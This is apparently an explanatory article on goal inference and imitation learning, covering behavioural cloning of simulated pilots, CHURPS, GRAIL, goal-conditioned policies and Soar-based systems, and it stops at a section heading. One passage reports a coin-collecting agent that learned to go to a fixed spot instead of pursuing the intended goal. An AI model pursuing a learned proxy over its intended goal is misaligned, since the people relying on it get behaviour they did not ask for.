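# Inferring expert goals from human behaviour to train learning agents

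## What it means to infer an expert's goals

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In artificial intelligence, it comes up when a machine has to learn a skill from an expert, a skilled performer whose behaviour researchers record. The expert is usually a person, though in several early tests it was a program. The machine can copy the expert's actions, or it can infer the goal behind them and find its own way to reach it.

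A driver brakes and stops at a kerb where someone is standing, either to collect a passenger or to let a pedestrian cross. Until the car stops, a camera and a pedal log would record the same thing in both cases. But the driver's goal affects what a learner should do on the next street, where a stranger is waiting at a bus stop. If the driver was collecting a passenger, the learner should drive past, because the stranger is not the passenger, whereas if the driver was giving way, the learner should check whether the stranger is about to step into the road. A learner trained only to brake when someone stands at the kerb will stop for the stranger in either case, and will then have no rule for moving off.

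Another driver's behaviour can fit more than one goal, which makes it hard for a self-driving car to interpret. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that has stopped near a junction with a gap in front of it. The driver may be making room for someone to merge, or may have forgotten to signal a right turn and be waiting for an oncoming vehicle that a building hides from the observer.

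### One trace, several descriptions

A trace is a time-ordered record of what the expert perceived and did. A very short trace for the driver might start at 0 seconds, with the car doing 30 km/h and a person standing at the kerb 35 metres ahead. At 2 seconds the driver brakes. At 6 seconds the car is stationary and the person is two metres away.

Researchers can describe this trace with more or fewer assumptions about the driver's goals. The description that assumes least is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s, in their survey of the field, *Learning from Observation*. Behavioural cloning fits such a policy directly to the expert's recorded situations and actions, and requires no assumptions about why the expert acted.

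A goal is a condition the expert is trying to bring about or maintain. A subgoal is a condition the expert pursues on the way to a further goal, and a plan is the arrangement of steps and subgoals the expert uses to reach that goal. A reward function assigns a numerical score r(s, a) to taking action a in situation s. An agent with a reward function looks for the policy that earns the largest expected total, r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A goal annotation, or goal label, marks a stretch of the trace with the goal the expert pursued there, and often with the object concerned.

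| Description of the trace | If the driver is collecting a passenger | If the driver is letting a pedestrian cross |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Person at the kerb ahead: brake | Person at the kerb ahead: brake |
| Goal | The person is in the car | The person is safely across the road |
| Subgoal | The car is within reach of the person | The car is stationary, short of the person's path |
| Plan | Pull in, stop, wait for the door to close, drive off | Brake, stop, wait for the road to clear, drive on |
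| Reward function | +10 when the person is aboard, −1 for each second spent | −100 for moving while the person is in the road, −1 for each second spent |
| Goal annotation | 2 s to 6 s: collect(person 1) | 2 s to 6 s: give_way(person 1) |

Only the policy is the same in both columns. The figures in the reward row are arbitrary, and doubling all of them would not change the best behaviour. A reward function can trade things off, such as the passenger's convenience against the delay, whereas a plain goal only sorts situations into those that satisfy it and those that do not.

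Goal recognition means inferring which goal an observed agent is pursuing. Plan recognition means inferring both the goal and the structure of steps towards it. The conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) traces plan recognition to a 1978 paper by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, who wanted to infer the goal and explain explicitly how each action served it. For the stationary car, a goal recogniser would output "collecting a passenger", and a plan recogniser would add that the car has stopped and the passenger has yet to board.

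### Action, outcome and intention

What an expert did, what happened as a result, and what the expert intended are different things, but they are easy to confuse. Suppose a driver brakes to let a pedestrian cross. The car stops and a queue forms behind it, though nobody intended the queue. If the pedestrian then waves the car on and stays put, the trace contains the driver's action and several outcomes, but not the outcome the driver intended.

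Very young children can handle that last case. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, with five purpose-built toys. One group watched an adult complete an act with each toy, such as pulling a small dumbbell apart. Another group watched the adult try and fail three times, with a hand slipping off the end of the dumbbell each time. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy. Children who had seen only failures completed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials (80%), compared with 38 of 50 (76%) for those who had seen it succeed. Two control groups, which saw neither the act nor an attempt at it, completed it in 24% and 20% of trials. Copying the adult's failed movements or their outcome would not have pulled the dumbbell apart.

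Meltzoff then had a mechanical device make the slipping movement in front of another thirty children. Only 10% of them pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of thirty who watched a person. Apparently the movement alone did not convey the goal, and the children also had to see the mover as something that has goals. This comparison used only one of the five toys, so it is weaker evidence than the first experiment.

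Inferring an expert's goal also depends on what else the expert could have done. *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms* (Lopes, Melo and colleagues, 2009) describes a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which infants watched a woman switch on a light panel by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, 21% did. The action and outcome were the same in both conditions, but a woman with free hands could have used them and chose not to, which suggests that using her forehead was part of her goal. *The question of 'what to imitate'* (Carpenter and Call, 2007) raises the same problem for robot designers. If a man with broken arms pushes a lever with his foot, a robot with working arms may do better to use its hands.

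Lopes and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model that gives each possible action separate scores for satisfying the learner's own preferences, reproducing the outcome, and serving the inferred intention. If actions A and B both lead to result Y and the demonstrator picks A, the two actions get the same outcome score, but A scores 1 for intention and B scores 0, since someone who cared only about Y could as well have picked B. The model takes a weighted sum of the scores, and it reproduces the forehead result whenever the weight on intention is above zero. Lopes and colleagues give no method for choosing the weights, so the model shows that the three kinds of information can be kept separate, but not how much a learner should rely on each.

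Engineers are often tempted to skip the third kind and treat the final state of a demonstration as its goal. According to *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), this shortcut can be a strong baseline when the expert is trying to reach an end state, but would fail for a task such as making a simulated "ant" robot jump. The robot is back on the ground when the jump ends, so the final state doesn't show that the goal was to jump.

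Mirsky and colleagues' tutorial advises against the term "intent recognition" because philosophers, soldiers and the general public mean different things by it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists four things a person's intention can be: an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. It adds that intentions are easy to reconstruct in hindsight. "Goal", as defined above, is deliberately narrower than "intention". Motivation is the wider notion of the reason for an action, and it includes higher goals, whatever triggered the action, and the constraints the expert was respecting. If the driver's goal is to have the passenger aboard, the motivation may include a train to catch and a rule against stopping on the crossing.

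### Asking the expert, or inferring from behaviour

There are two sources of information about goals. Researchers can ask the expert, or they can infer the goal from what the expert did.

Könik and Laird (2002), in *Hierarchical Procedural Knowledge Learning Through Observation using Inductive Logic Programming*, designed a system in which experts label their own behaviour. An interface records a trace of the expert playing the computer game Quake, and the expert marks intervals of the trace with the operators being carried out. In the agent-building framework Soar, an operator is a unit of behaviour with conditions for starting, acting and stopping, and it may contain sub-operators. For example, the expert might label an interval get_item(item1), with goto_door(door3) nested inside it.

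Labelling takes the expert's time and requires a vocabulary. Könik and Laird note that the interface must already represent any object the expert might want to name. In *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain*, van Lent and Laird had presented learning by observation as attractive because the expert only has to demonstrate the task. Labelling loses some of that advantage but adds information the trace does not contain.

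A teacher can also correct a guess, which may be less work than supplying the whole goal. Kirk, Mininger and Laird (2016), in *Learning task goals interactively with visual demonstrations*, taught puzzles to Rosie, a tabletop robot arm. Describing the goal of the Eight Puzzle to Rosie had previously taken 69 words. In the newer method, the teacher sets out the finished position, and the software compares it with the starting position and keeps the relations that changed, plus other facts about the objects involved. It is difficult to separate the facts that define the goal from those that merely happen to be true.

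Rosie's first guess at the goal of the Tower of Hanoi, a stacking puzzle, included two unnecessary relations ("below" and "larger than"). It also left out the two smaller blocks, because they were already in the right order before the demonstration and didn't change. Rosie printed the guess in plain English, and the teacher corrected it by telling Rosie to ignore the two relations and consider the two blocks.

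Another weakness of asking is that people can be wrong about what to ask for. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) attributes many badly specified goals to people's mistaken beliefs about a robot's state and abilities, and tests whether language models can notice these mistaken beliefs and ask the user clarifying questions.

Inference spares the expert all this, but it requires assumptions about how people choose actions. An observer must assume how someone with a given goal would behave before treating behaviour as evidence for that goal. Mirsky and colleagues include among these assumptions whether the actor is indifferent to being watched, is hiding the goal, or is acting to make it obvious.

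How an observer interprets the stopped car at the junction depends heavily on such assumptions. Hanna and colleagues assume that drivers are nearly rational and mostly take low-cost routes to their goals. For each candidate goal, their algorithm computes the cost of the best route from the start, and the cost of what the car actually did followed by the best route from there. The candidate's score is exp(β × (best cost − actual cost)), where β sets how strictly they assume the driver optimises. The algorithm then multiplies each score by the candidate's prior probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the observer's belief.

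Suppose cost is measured in seconds and β is 0.5. On an empty road, the right turn takes at least 10 seconds, and the stop increases that to 16. The score is exp(−3), about 0.05, so the stop looks like strong evidence against the right turn. If an oncoming car is hidden behind the building, however, the best possible turn also takes 16 seconds, so the difference is zero and the score rises to 1. Changing only the observer's assumption about what the driver could see makes the same stop about twenty times more probable for a driver who wants to turn right. Hanna and colleagues therefore infer the goal and the hidden vehicle together. In their test scenarios, they found that this gave more accurate beliefs and avoided collisions that happened with other methods.

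People are not always nearly rational. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) makes the milder assumption that the demonstrator is a boundedly rational planner, one who plans sensibly but within limits.

Inferring a goal also requires specifying which goals are possible. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines a goal recognition problem as a description of the domain, a starting state, a sequence of observed actions and a finite set of candidate goals that includes the true goal. If "delivering a parcel" isn't in the set, it can't be inferred, however much footage there is of the car at the kerb. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, replaces the list of goals with a space of possible reward functions, but many of these can explain the same behaviour.

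### Why a goal is worth having

The main attraction of inferring goals is transfer. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) contrast a cloned policy, which depends on the conditions it was trained in, with a reward, which can in principle carry over to settings where the same actions have different effects. This transfer is not guaranteed, because demonstrations from a single environment generally leave part of the reward undetermined. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) had already proposed learning goals separately from actions because clones without goals could fail entirely in unfamiliar situations.

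One rule that Könik and Laird's system learned gives a feel for how transfer works. To pick a door, the rule looks up which item the agent is currently trying to get, finds the shortest path to the room containing it, and selects the door on that path. Change the item and the rule still applies. (The training examples were randomly generated in a simplified model of Quake, so this was a test of the learning method and not yet of learning from people.)

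An agent can also use a goal to decide when to stop. Könik and Laird's design includes a goal condition for each operator, which the system learns by comparing moments when the expert ended the activity with moments when the expert continued. For the driver at the kerb, the goal "the person is in the car" specifies when the activity is finished, which the rule "brake when someone stands at the kerb" leaves out.

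People can also inspect a readable goal, which gives them a chance of noticing if it is wrong. Rosie's teacher could repair the Tower of Hanoi goal because it was in a form that a person could read and dispute. Bain and Sammut complained that the rule sets produced by cloning, by contrast, were often very large and difficult to understand.

Researchers who want AI systems to act on human intentions care about inferring goals because behaviour that looks right can come from the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had required the same actions.

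## Copying actions, and what learning goals adds

Learning to fly a simulated aircraft became a benchmark for behavioural cloning in the 1990s. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) recorded three people flying and built autopilots from the recordings. They set out to copy actions, but this worked only after they also supplied some information about goals.

### Learning to Fly

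Each person flew the same plan 30 times. It had seven stages: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out and fly on, turn right to a set heading, turn left back towards the runway, line up with it, descend, and land. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the action along with the altitude, airspeed, heading, angles of the nose and wings, distance from the runway and other readings. It took these readings from slightly before the action to allow for the pilot's reaction time. Each flight produced up to 1,000 of these events, with about 90,000 in total.

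A program called C4.5 then turned the events into decision trees. A decision tree is a nest of if-then tests on the aircraft's state, with a control setting at the end of each branch. Bain and Sammut print the tree learned for the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, during one pilot's take-off. It needs only two tests to get the plane off the ground. If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the tree holds the stick level. Otherwise it pulls the stick back hard, provided the aircraft is moving.

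The researchers kept each pilot's data separate because pilots fly the same flight plan differently. One pilot may hold a steady altitude with the throttle and another with small, regular movements of the elevators.

According to van Lent and Laird, the researchers first learned trees from whole flights, but these trees could not fly the plane. The researchers then divided each flight into its seven stages and learned a separate tree for each of the four controls (elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps) in each stage, making 28 trees in total. With these trees, the plane took off, followed the flight plan and landed.

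Van Lent and Laird attribute much of the early failure to missing goal knowledge. A pilot at 1,000 feet may want to climb or descend depending on the stage of the flight, so similar readings can call for different actions. A single tree could in principle have distinguished these cases using the heading and the distance to the runway, but it would have had to learn the structure of the flight plan by itself. The researchers made other changes to the data at about the same time, so nobody knows exactly how much of the improvement came from the stages.

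Dividing the flights this way is a form of goal annotation, with labels such as "climb to 2,000 feet". The experimenters supplied the labels and could be fairly confident in them because they had told the pilots what to do in each stage. But the trees did not learn the labels. When the autopilot flew, hand-written code detected which stage it had reached and switched to the matching set of trees, so any knowledge of when one goal ends and the next begins was in that code.

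The autopilot flew more smoothly than the people it copied. Sammut and colleagues called this the "clean-up effect", which an earlier cloning study had also found. A pilot's log contains many stray movements and corrections after lapses of attention, and these vary from flight to flight. C4.5 prunes branches supported by little or inconsistent evidence, so the remaining tree is closer to the pilot's usual practice. The researchers increased the pruning until a tree could no longer control the plane, then kept the smallest one that still could.

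### Why clones are brittle

Pruning also removes some of the corrections a pilot makes after drifting off course, so the clone may be worse at recovering when it drifts.

Drifting is the standard weakness of behavioural cloning. Burnwal and colleagues explain that a small mistake takes the clone into a situation the expert never got into, where it has no example to follow. Its next action is a guess, which can take it further from the situations the expert encountered. Even if a clone picks a seriously wrong action only once in 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such action over a flight of 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

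More demonstrations help because they cover more situations, and recording them with added disturbances also helps. Bain and Sammut think these improvements are limited because a clone does not represent how an action serves a goal. Van Lent and Laird add that the trees were useless once the flight plan or the type of aircraft changed. The trees also contained no information about what an action would do, so a planner could not use them to work out a new route.

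A clone can also go wrong in situations its data does cover. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, separates drift from failing to fit the expert's actions in the first place and from averaging different strategies that each work alone. If half the pilots pass a tower on the left and half on the right, a clone that averages their actions flies into it. Keeping each pilot's data separate partly prevented this, though a single pilot can also be inconsistent.

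Bratko (1997) wanted to use clones for another purpose, to understand what skilled operators do and teach it to less skilled ones. Bratko wrote that a description of an operator's strategy would ideally use goals, subgoals, plans and the causal links between actions and conditions, which is far more than a list of situations and stick positions provides.

### CHURPS: asking the expert how the controls work

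One way to add this knowledge is to ask for it. David Stirling's CHURPS (Compressed Heuristic Universal Reaction Planners), which Bain and Sammut describe, starts from "influence factors" that the expert supplies. These are numbers between 0 and 1 for how directly each control affects each quantity the expert cares about. Bain and Sammut give an example with five controls and three quantities:

| Quantity | Control A | Control B | Control C | Control D | Control F |
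|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Suppose the goal is to double Y while keeping X and Z constant. For a large change, the planning algorithm picks the control with the most influence on the quantity, which for Y is C. But C also disturbs Z a little, so the algorithm adds Z to the list of quantities to correct. For a small change, it gives priority to controls with a secondary influence, and it picks B because C is already in use and A would disturb X. The resulting plan is to control Y with C and Z with B.

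An expert doesn't have time to reason this way in the middle of a task, so Stirling ran the algorithm in advance. He ran it on every combination of zero, small and large deviations, including cases where controls had failed, and used C4.5 to compress the resulting plans into decision trees. While the system runs, a tree chooses which control to use, and a conventional controller moves that control until the quantity reaches its target.

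Stirling applied CHURPS to a simulated steel mill and to the same flight simulator. Bain and Sammut report that it produced smoother and more robust controllers than cloning did. It also required much more from the expert. For cloning, the instruction for the left turn was roughly to keep turning until the heading was between 140 and 180 degrees. For CHURPS, someone had to specify a roll of 25 degrees, plus or minus 2, target ranges for pitch, airspeed and climb speed, and a final return to zero roll.

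People can supply some of this knowledge more easily than the rest. Bain and Sammut also describe Parvaz, a system by Shiraz and Sammut in which trainers corrected an autopilot either by editing its rules or by taking over the controls. The trainers could write rules for most of the flight, but in the hardest parts, especially landing, some found it easier to take over and demonstrate.

### GRAIL (1990s): learning goals and effects separately

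Bain and Sammut wanted the robustness of CHURPS without so many questions for the expert. Their method, GRAIL (1990s), short for Goal-directed Reactive Abduction from Inductive Learning, learns both kinds of knowledge from recordings. It has three steps:

1. From the trace, learn effects rules, which give the change in the aircraft that follows from each control setting.
2. From the same kind of trace, learn goal rules, which give the value the pilot seems to be aiming for in each situation.
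3. While flying, look up the current goal value, work out the change needed to reach it, and choose the control setting whose predicted effect is nearest to that change.

Bain and Sammut's main example is elevation, the angle of the nose above the horizon. Their effects rules came from a single trace. With the elevators at −0.28 (stick back), the nose rises at a speed of 3. At −0.19 it rises at 1, at 0 it does not move, and at 0.9 (stick forward) it falls at 1.

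The goal rules are a list of tests, and the controller uses the first one that holds. Rounded to the nearest foot, they are:

| Test, in order | Goal elevation |
|---|---|
| Distance greater than −4,008 feet | 0 |
| Height above 1,999 feet | 20 |
| Height above 1,919 feet | 40 |
| Height above 68 feet | 100 |
| Distance of −4,153 feet or less | 40 |
| None of the above | 20 |

The simulator logs angles in tenths of a degree, so 100 presumably means 10 degrees. The rules make sense as a take-off in which the plane keeps its nose level along the runway, lifts it a little, climbs steeply, then levels off in two steps near 2,000 feet.

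Suppose the aircraft has left the runway and is at 1,000 feet with an elevation of 97. The fourth test applies, so the goal is 100. The controller subtracts the current elevation from the goal to get a wanted elevation speed of 3. One effects rule predicts that speed, so the controller sets the elevators to −0.28. At an elevation of 99, the wanted speed is 1, and the controller changes the setting to −0.19. At 98, the wanted speed is 2, which is equally far from the speeds the two rules predict, so the controller picks the rule that covers more of the training data. At 100, it centres the stick.

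When the aircraft climbs to 1,920 feet with its nose still at 100, the third test applies and the goal drops to 40. The wanted speed is now 40 − 100 = −60, far outside the range of the effects rules, so the controller uses the nearest available value, −1, and pushes the stick forward to 0.9. Only the goal has changed, and the effects rules are the same. An ordinary clone would need separate branches for climbing and levelling off, each with its own stick settings.

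Bain and Sammut compared the size of the resulting programs with those from ordinary cloning:

| Stage and measure | Ordinary cloning | GRAIL (1990s) |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off: lines of code | 221 | 65 |
| Take-off: training examples | 1,804 | 1,014 |
| Take-off: traces | 30 | 1 |
| Landing: lines of code | 8,542 | 680 |
| Landing: training examples | 8,428 | 3,072 |
| Landing: traces | 30 | 5 |

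GRAIL (1990s) used one trace instead of 30, but it got many more examples out of each flight. It took a sample about every 0.2 seconds, whereas ordinary cloning recorded an example only when the pilot moved a control. For take-off, GRAIL still used a bit more than half as many examples as the older method.

The landing figures need a bigger caveat, because the new controller did not land. Bain and Sammut call its approach to the runway reasonable, but say it had not yet matched the older clone. Its program is one-twelfth the size, but this is less impressive because it does less. Bain and Sammut also expected GRAIL (1990s) to cope better with changed starting conditions, but had not yet shown that it did.

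It is also debatable how much of the pilot's purpose these goal rules capture. They record target angles at particular places. A pilot levels off at 2,000 feet because the flight plan gives that height, but the rule contains only the number 1,999, not the reason for it. If the plan changed to 3,000 feet, the goal rules would still level the aircraft off at the old height, although the effects rules would remain usable. Bain and Sammut accept that distance and height are too limited to express a pilot's goals, and that human pilots use much else to set them. People also still chose which quantities the effects rules should cover.

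### Reusing learned manoeuvres

GRAIL (1990s) was not tested on a changed flight. Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, kept the division between goal settings and the skill of achieving them, and built a system that flew manoeuvres in turbulence on a realistic simulator. They then reused the learned manoeuvres on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. They used model trees, which have an equation at the end of each branch, instead of ordinary decision trees, which have a single fixed value there. They also improved performance by allowing for pilots' reaction times and their habit of anticipating the next goal. They concluded that their clones were robust, reusable and readable, unlike the 1992 clones.

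Šuc, Bratko and Sammut (2004), in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, cite both of these systems as goal-directed successors to the original cloning, and tested a related idea with numbers. They call an ordinary clone a direct controller, Action = f(State). Their own controllers are indirect. They have a learned model of how the aircraft responds and a learned description of the course the pilot tends to follow, and they choose the action that the model predicts will bring the aircraft closest to that course:

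Action = argmin over A of diff(model(State, A), Trajectory)

Their pilots flew a circuit through eight square "windows in the sky", each 200 feet across, and then landed. From the recordings, a program learned rules that gave directions but not amounts, such as "the further left the next window is, the further left the aircraft banks". The researchers turned these into formulas. In one simple version, roll = −1.8 × (angle to the window), so the aircraft banks 18 degrees left when the window is 10 degrees to the left.

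They then tested ten clones that had flown the original circuit perfectly. In turbulence, which was absent from the training flights, all ten completed the task at least partly, meaning that they flew through at least five windows, missed any others by less than 100 feet, and landed. Eight of the ten also met this standard on a changed circuit with a climbing right turn that no pilot had demonstrated.

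This is good evidence that clones of this kind can transfer to a new route. It is weaker evidence that they had learned the pilots' goals, because the researchers supplied the goals as windows and gave the clone the angle to the next window. The clones learned how to pursue the goals they were given. The rule for airspeed used absolute positions and remained specific to the original circuit. The ten clones were also a selected group. The researchers generated 50 clones from the learned rules, and 27 of them managed at least part of the original circuit.

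In *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*, Morales and Sammut (2004) took useful actions from human traces and added an exploration phase, so that the learner could also try actions of its own.

### Goal-conditioned imitation

Modern systems usually replace the decision trees with neural networks, and many give the network a goal g as an extra input, so the policy π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, g). Training still raises the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's actions. One network can then serve many goals, but *GCImOpt* (2026) points out that this requires recordings of the expert carrying out several different tasks.

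The recordings often don't name a goal, so the usual method is to assign one afterwards. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes how the training program picks a moment in a trace, then a later moment in the same trace, and treats the later state as the goal. If a driver heading for the station gets lost, the recording still shows how to reach the place where the car ended up. This makes imperfect data easy to use, but the labels record outcomes, which can be very different from what the driver intended.

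Such policies also often fail to combine parts of different demonstrations. If some traces run from home to the station and others from the station to the airport, a policy may fail to get from home to the airport, because no single trace connects the two. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) explains that goal-conditioned cloning has no mechanism for working out what is reachable beyond the transitions in its demonstrations. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) distinguishes this problem from reaching a goal that is absent from the training data, such as a town that no recorded driver visited. Adding a goal to the input doesn't by itself solve either problem.

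Giving a clone the expert's goal helps when that goal varies. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in a small maze, using a program as the expert and changing the goal from one run to the next. A clone that was given the goal reached full accuracy with enough data, while one that was not given it never did, even after training on every possible move.

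A third learner needed less data than the other two. One part of it supplied the next position on the way to the goal, and the other chose the action that leads there. The choice of action did not depend on the goal, since moving one square to the right requires the action "right" wherever the agent is heading. The elevator rules in GRAIL (1990s) were simple for the same reason. However, Morin and colleagues made the learner's task easier by giving it the correct next position instead of having it predict one.

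Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, tested the same two-part design on recordings of people, but the learner had to predict the next state. Their work is a parallel development to GRAIL (1990s), which it does not cite. A human player steered a box to a series of targets in order on four two-dimensional maps, 50 times per map. To predict the next state, the learner found the most similar moment in the recordings with the same current target and looked up what came next. Ordinary cloning needed about three times as many demonstrations on average to do as well, and up to five times as many. With all 50 demonstrations, the two methods performed almost equally well, each reaching at least 95% of the targets, so the advantage of the two-part design was that it needed less data.

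The advantage of predicting the player's next state comes from places where the player was inconsistent. Suppose that at one spot the player steers left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half. A clone trained to minimise squared error with a single output will output 0 and be wrong by 1 every time. If the clone is also given the player's next position, it can pick the correct side and the error disappears. Schäfer and colleagues prove that adding the true next state as an input can never increase the expected error of the best possible predictor. In their maps, it helped most around the targets. A badly predicted next state can cancel the benefit.

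The gain was smaller in a modern video game, where agents worked from images and had to pass 11 milestones in a practice level. Cloning needed 66% more demonstrations to reach an 80% success rate.

When the researchers replaced the human player on the maps with a planning program that always took the best action, the two-part learner needed a fifth as many demonstrations to reach 90% performance. The program's next state was easier to predict than a person's. Tests that use a program as the expert, such as the maze test, may therefore make this kind of learning look easier than it is with people.

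## Agents trained on goals that experts label themselves

In *Learning to Fly*, hand-written code determined when the autopilot moved from one stage of the flight to the next. Between 1998 and 2006, researchers at the University of Michigan built systems to learn this knowledge instead. Experts labelled the goals in their own recordings, and the software learned when to start and stop pursuing each goal.

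The Michigan group wanted this for practical reasons. It had already built TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft alongside people in training exercises. Wallace (2009), in *Behavior Bounding*, explains that such a program has to fly as an expert would because it fills a role normally held by a person. If it shoots down enemy planes in a way no pilot would, the trainees get the wrong practice.

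The usual way to build such an agent is to interview an expert and turn the answers into rules, which takes a long time. The Soar Quakebot, a program that plays the computer game Quake II, had 100 operators and 715 rules. Wallace reports that interviews work fairly well for dividing a task into goals and subgoals, but produce many errors in the finer detail. Experts have to explain things they normally just do, and engineers have to turn those explanations into rules for a subject they may barely know. This is a good argument for having experts label the goals, which they can explain, while the software learns the detail from the recording of their behaviour.

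### Operators in Soar

All the Michigan systems were designed to produce rules for Soar. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes a cognitive architecture as infrastructure that stays the same from task to task and learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge. According to Soar's documentation, its designers assume that all deliberate, goal-oriented behaviour consists of choosing operators and applying them to a state, which represents the current situation, until the agent reaches its goal.

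van Lent and Laird describe four kinds of if-then rule that an agent can use:

| Rule | What it does | Example for a pilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Starts an operator | If the mission is beginning, start "take off" |
| Action | Acts while the operator is running | If "take off" is running and the aircraft is fast enough, pull back the stick |
| Termination | Stops the operator | If "take off" is running and the aircraft has reached its target height, stop "take off" |
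| State elaboration | Adds a fact to the state, whichever operator is running | If current height equals cruising height, add "cruising height achieved" |

When Soar selects an operator that has no action rules of its own, it creates a subgoal and works through a series of sub-operators. For example, "patrol this area" might contain the sub-operators "fly to the area", "fly away from it" and "fly back".

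An operator of this kind serves as a goal label because it names both an activity and the condition that ends it. An expert who labels part of a recording "fly to the area" states the purpose of the flying but not exactly what counts as arriving, which the software has to learn.

### Observo-Soar: learning when goals change

Observo-Soar (1998) was van Lent and Laird's first attempt. They wanted to combine behavioural cloning, which had worked in a fast, noisy flight simulator, with Xuemei Wang's OBSERVER, a system that learned knowledge a planner could use.

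OBSERVER learned operators, which are actions such as picking up a part, by watching an expert plan the manufacture of machine parts. To learn when the expert could use an operator, it started with every fact that was true just before one use, then removed any fact that was missing before another use. If the light was on the first time the expert picked up a part and off the second time, having the light on could not be a requirement. To learn the operator's effects, OBSERVER compared the situation before and after each use. For example, picking up a part removes the fact "on table" and adds "is holding".

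OBSERVER's approach works when nothing changes unless the expert acts. In a flight simulator, the aircraft keeps moving even when the pilot does nothing, so a single observation can be misleading. OBSERVER also did not use the expert's goals.

Observo-Soar does. At each time step, the recording contains the sensor readings and any actions the expert took, and the expert also declares when a goal begins or ends. Learning then proceeds as follows:

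1. Soar runs the rules learned so far on the same sensor readings that the expert receives.
2. An error detector compares the actions and goals these rules produce with the expert's. It treats any difference as an error.
3. If the expert has started a goal and the learned rules have not, the learner writes a proposal rule. Its conditions are the sensor features that changed last before the expert started the goal.
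4. If the expert has ended a goal, the learner writes a termination rule in the same way, from the features that changed last before the ending.
5. When the expert makes the same switch again, the learner loosens the rule by removing or modifying conditions that did not change this time.

Van Lent and Laird chose the most recent changes because they thought one of them had probably triggered the change of goal. A pilot who starts a turn just after a waypoint light comes on is probably responding to the light.

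A test of Observo-Soar used a "racetrack", a patrol pattern in which an aircraft takes off, flies to a position, flies away for a set distance and then flies back. The expert in this test was a small version of TacAir-Soar, not a person. It divided the task into two main goals, taking off and flying the racetrack, and split the second into flying to the position, flying away from it and flying back.

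At the start of the recording, TacAir-Soar declares take-off as its goal. Observo-Soar has no operator for take-off, so it writes a proposal rule from the features that have just changed. Because the simulator has only just started, many features have just appeared, and all of them become conditions of the rule, though most have nothing to do with taking off. The rule still fires at the right moment, since an aircraft on this mission takes off only once, at the beginning.

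The rule for ending take-off is much better. Just before TacAir-Soar marks the goal as achieved, three features appear: "heading achieved", "altitude achieved" and "speed achieved". Observo-Soar makes these the conditions for stopping, which exactly match those TacAir-Soar used.

The next switch is harder for Observo-Soar to learn. TacAir-Soar stops flying to the position and begins the outbound leg when it is less than 3,000 metres away. (Van Lent and Laird sometimes call this the inbound leg, but the outbound leg follows arrival.) In their example, the range reading at the switch is 2,987 metres, so Observo-Soar learns to begin the leg when the range is exactly 2,987 metres, which is too specific to be useful as a general rule.

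Observo-Soar has a sensor feature for the range at which the aircraft counts as having arrived, 3,000, but it cannot detect that the current range has fallen below that number. After a second observation, it adds the new value as an alternative, so the rule becomes "the range is 2,987 or it is this other number". If an aircraft covers 20 metres between readings, and the readings are in whole metres, the first one below 3,000 could be any of the 20 values from 2,980 to 2,999. Observo-Soar would have to observe all 20, whereas a person would write "less than 3,000" after one or two.

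Van Lent and Laird hoped that a later version would learn this comparison as a state elaboration, creating a new feature such as "position achieved" that other rules could use. They knew of no earlier work on learning from observation that had tried to learn state elaborations.

Observo-Soar learned nine rules for the racetrack, and van Lent and Laird judged all but the take-off proposal rule to be reasonable versions of the expert's knowledge. That standard is generous if it accepts a rule that waits for exactly 2,987 metres. The rules also could not have flown the aircraft, because the system learned only when to start and stop operators, not what to do while they were running. The 1992 autopilot learned what to do during each stage of the flight, but not when to start and stop the stages.

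Using TacAir-Soar as the expert also made the test easier. Its developers had created the sensor features for it, and van Lent and Laird left them unchanged. The end of take-off was easy to learn because "altitude achieved" was already a feature. A human pilot might end take-off based on some combination of engine sound, view and habit that no feature describes.

### KnoMic: from goal changes to working rules

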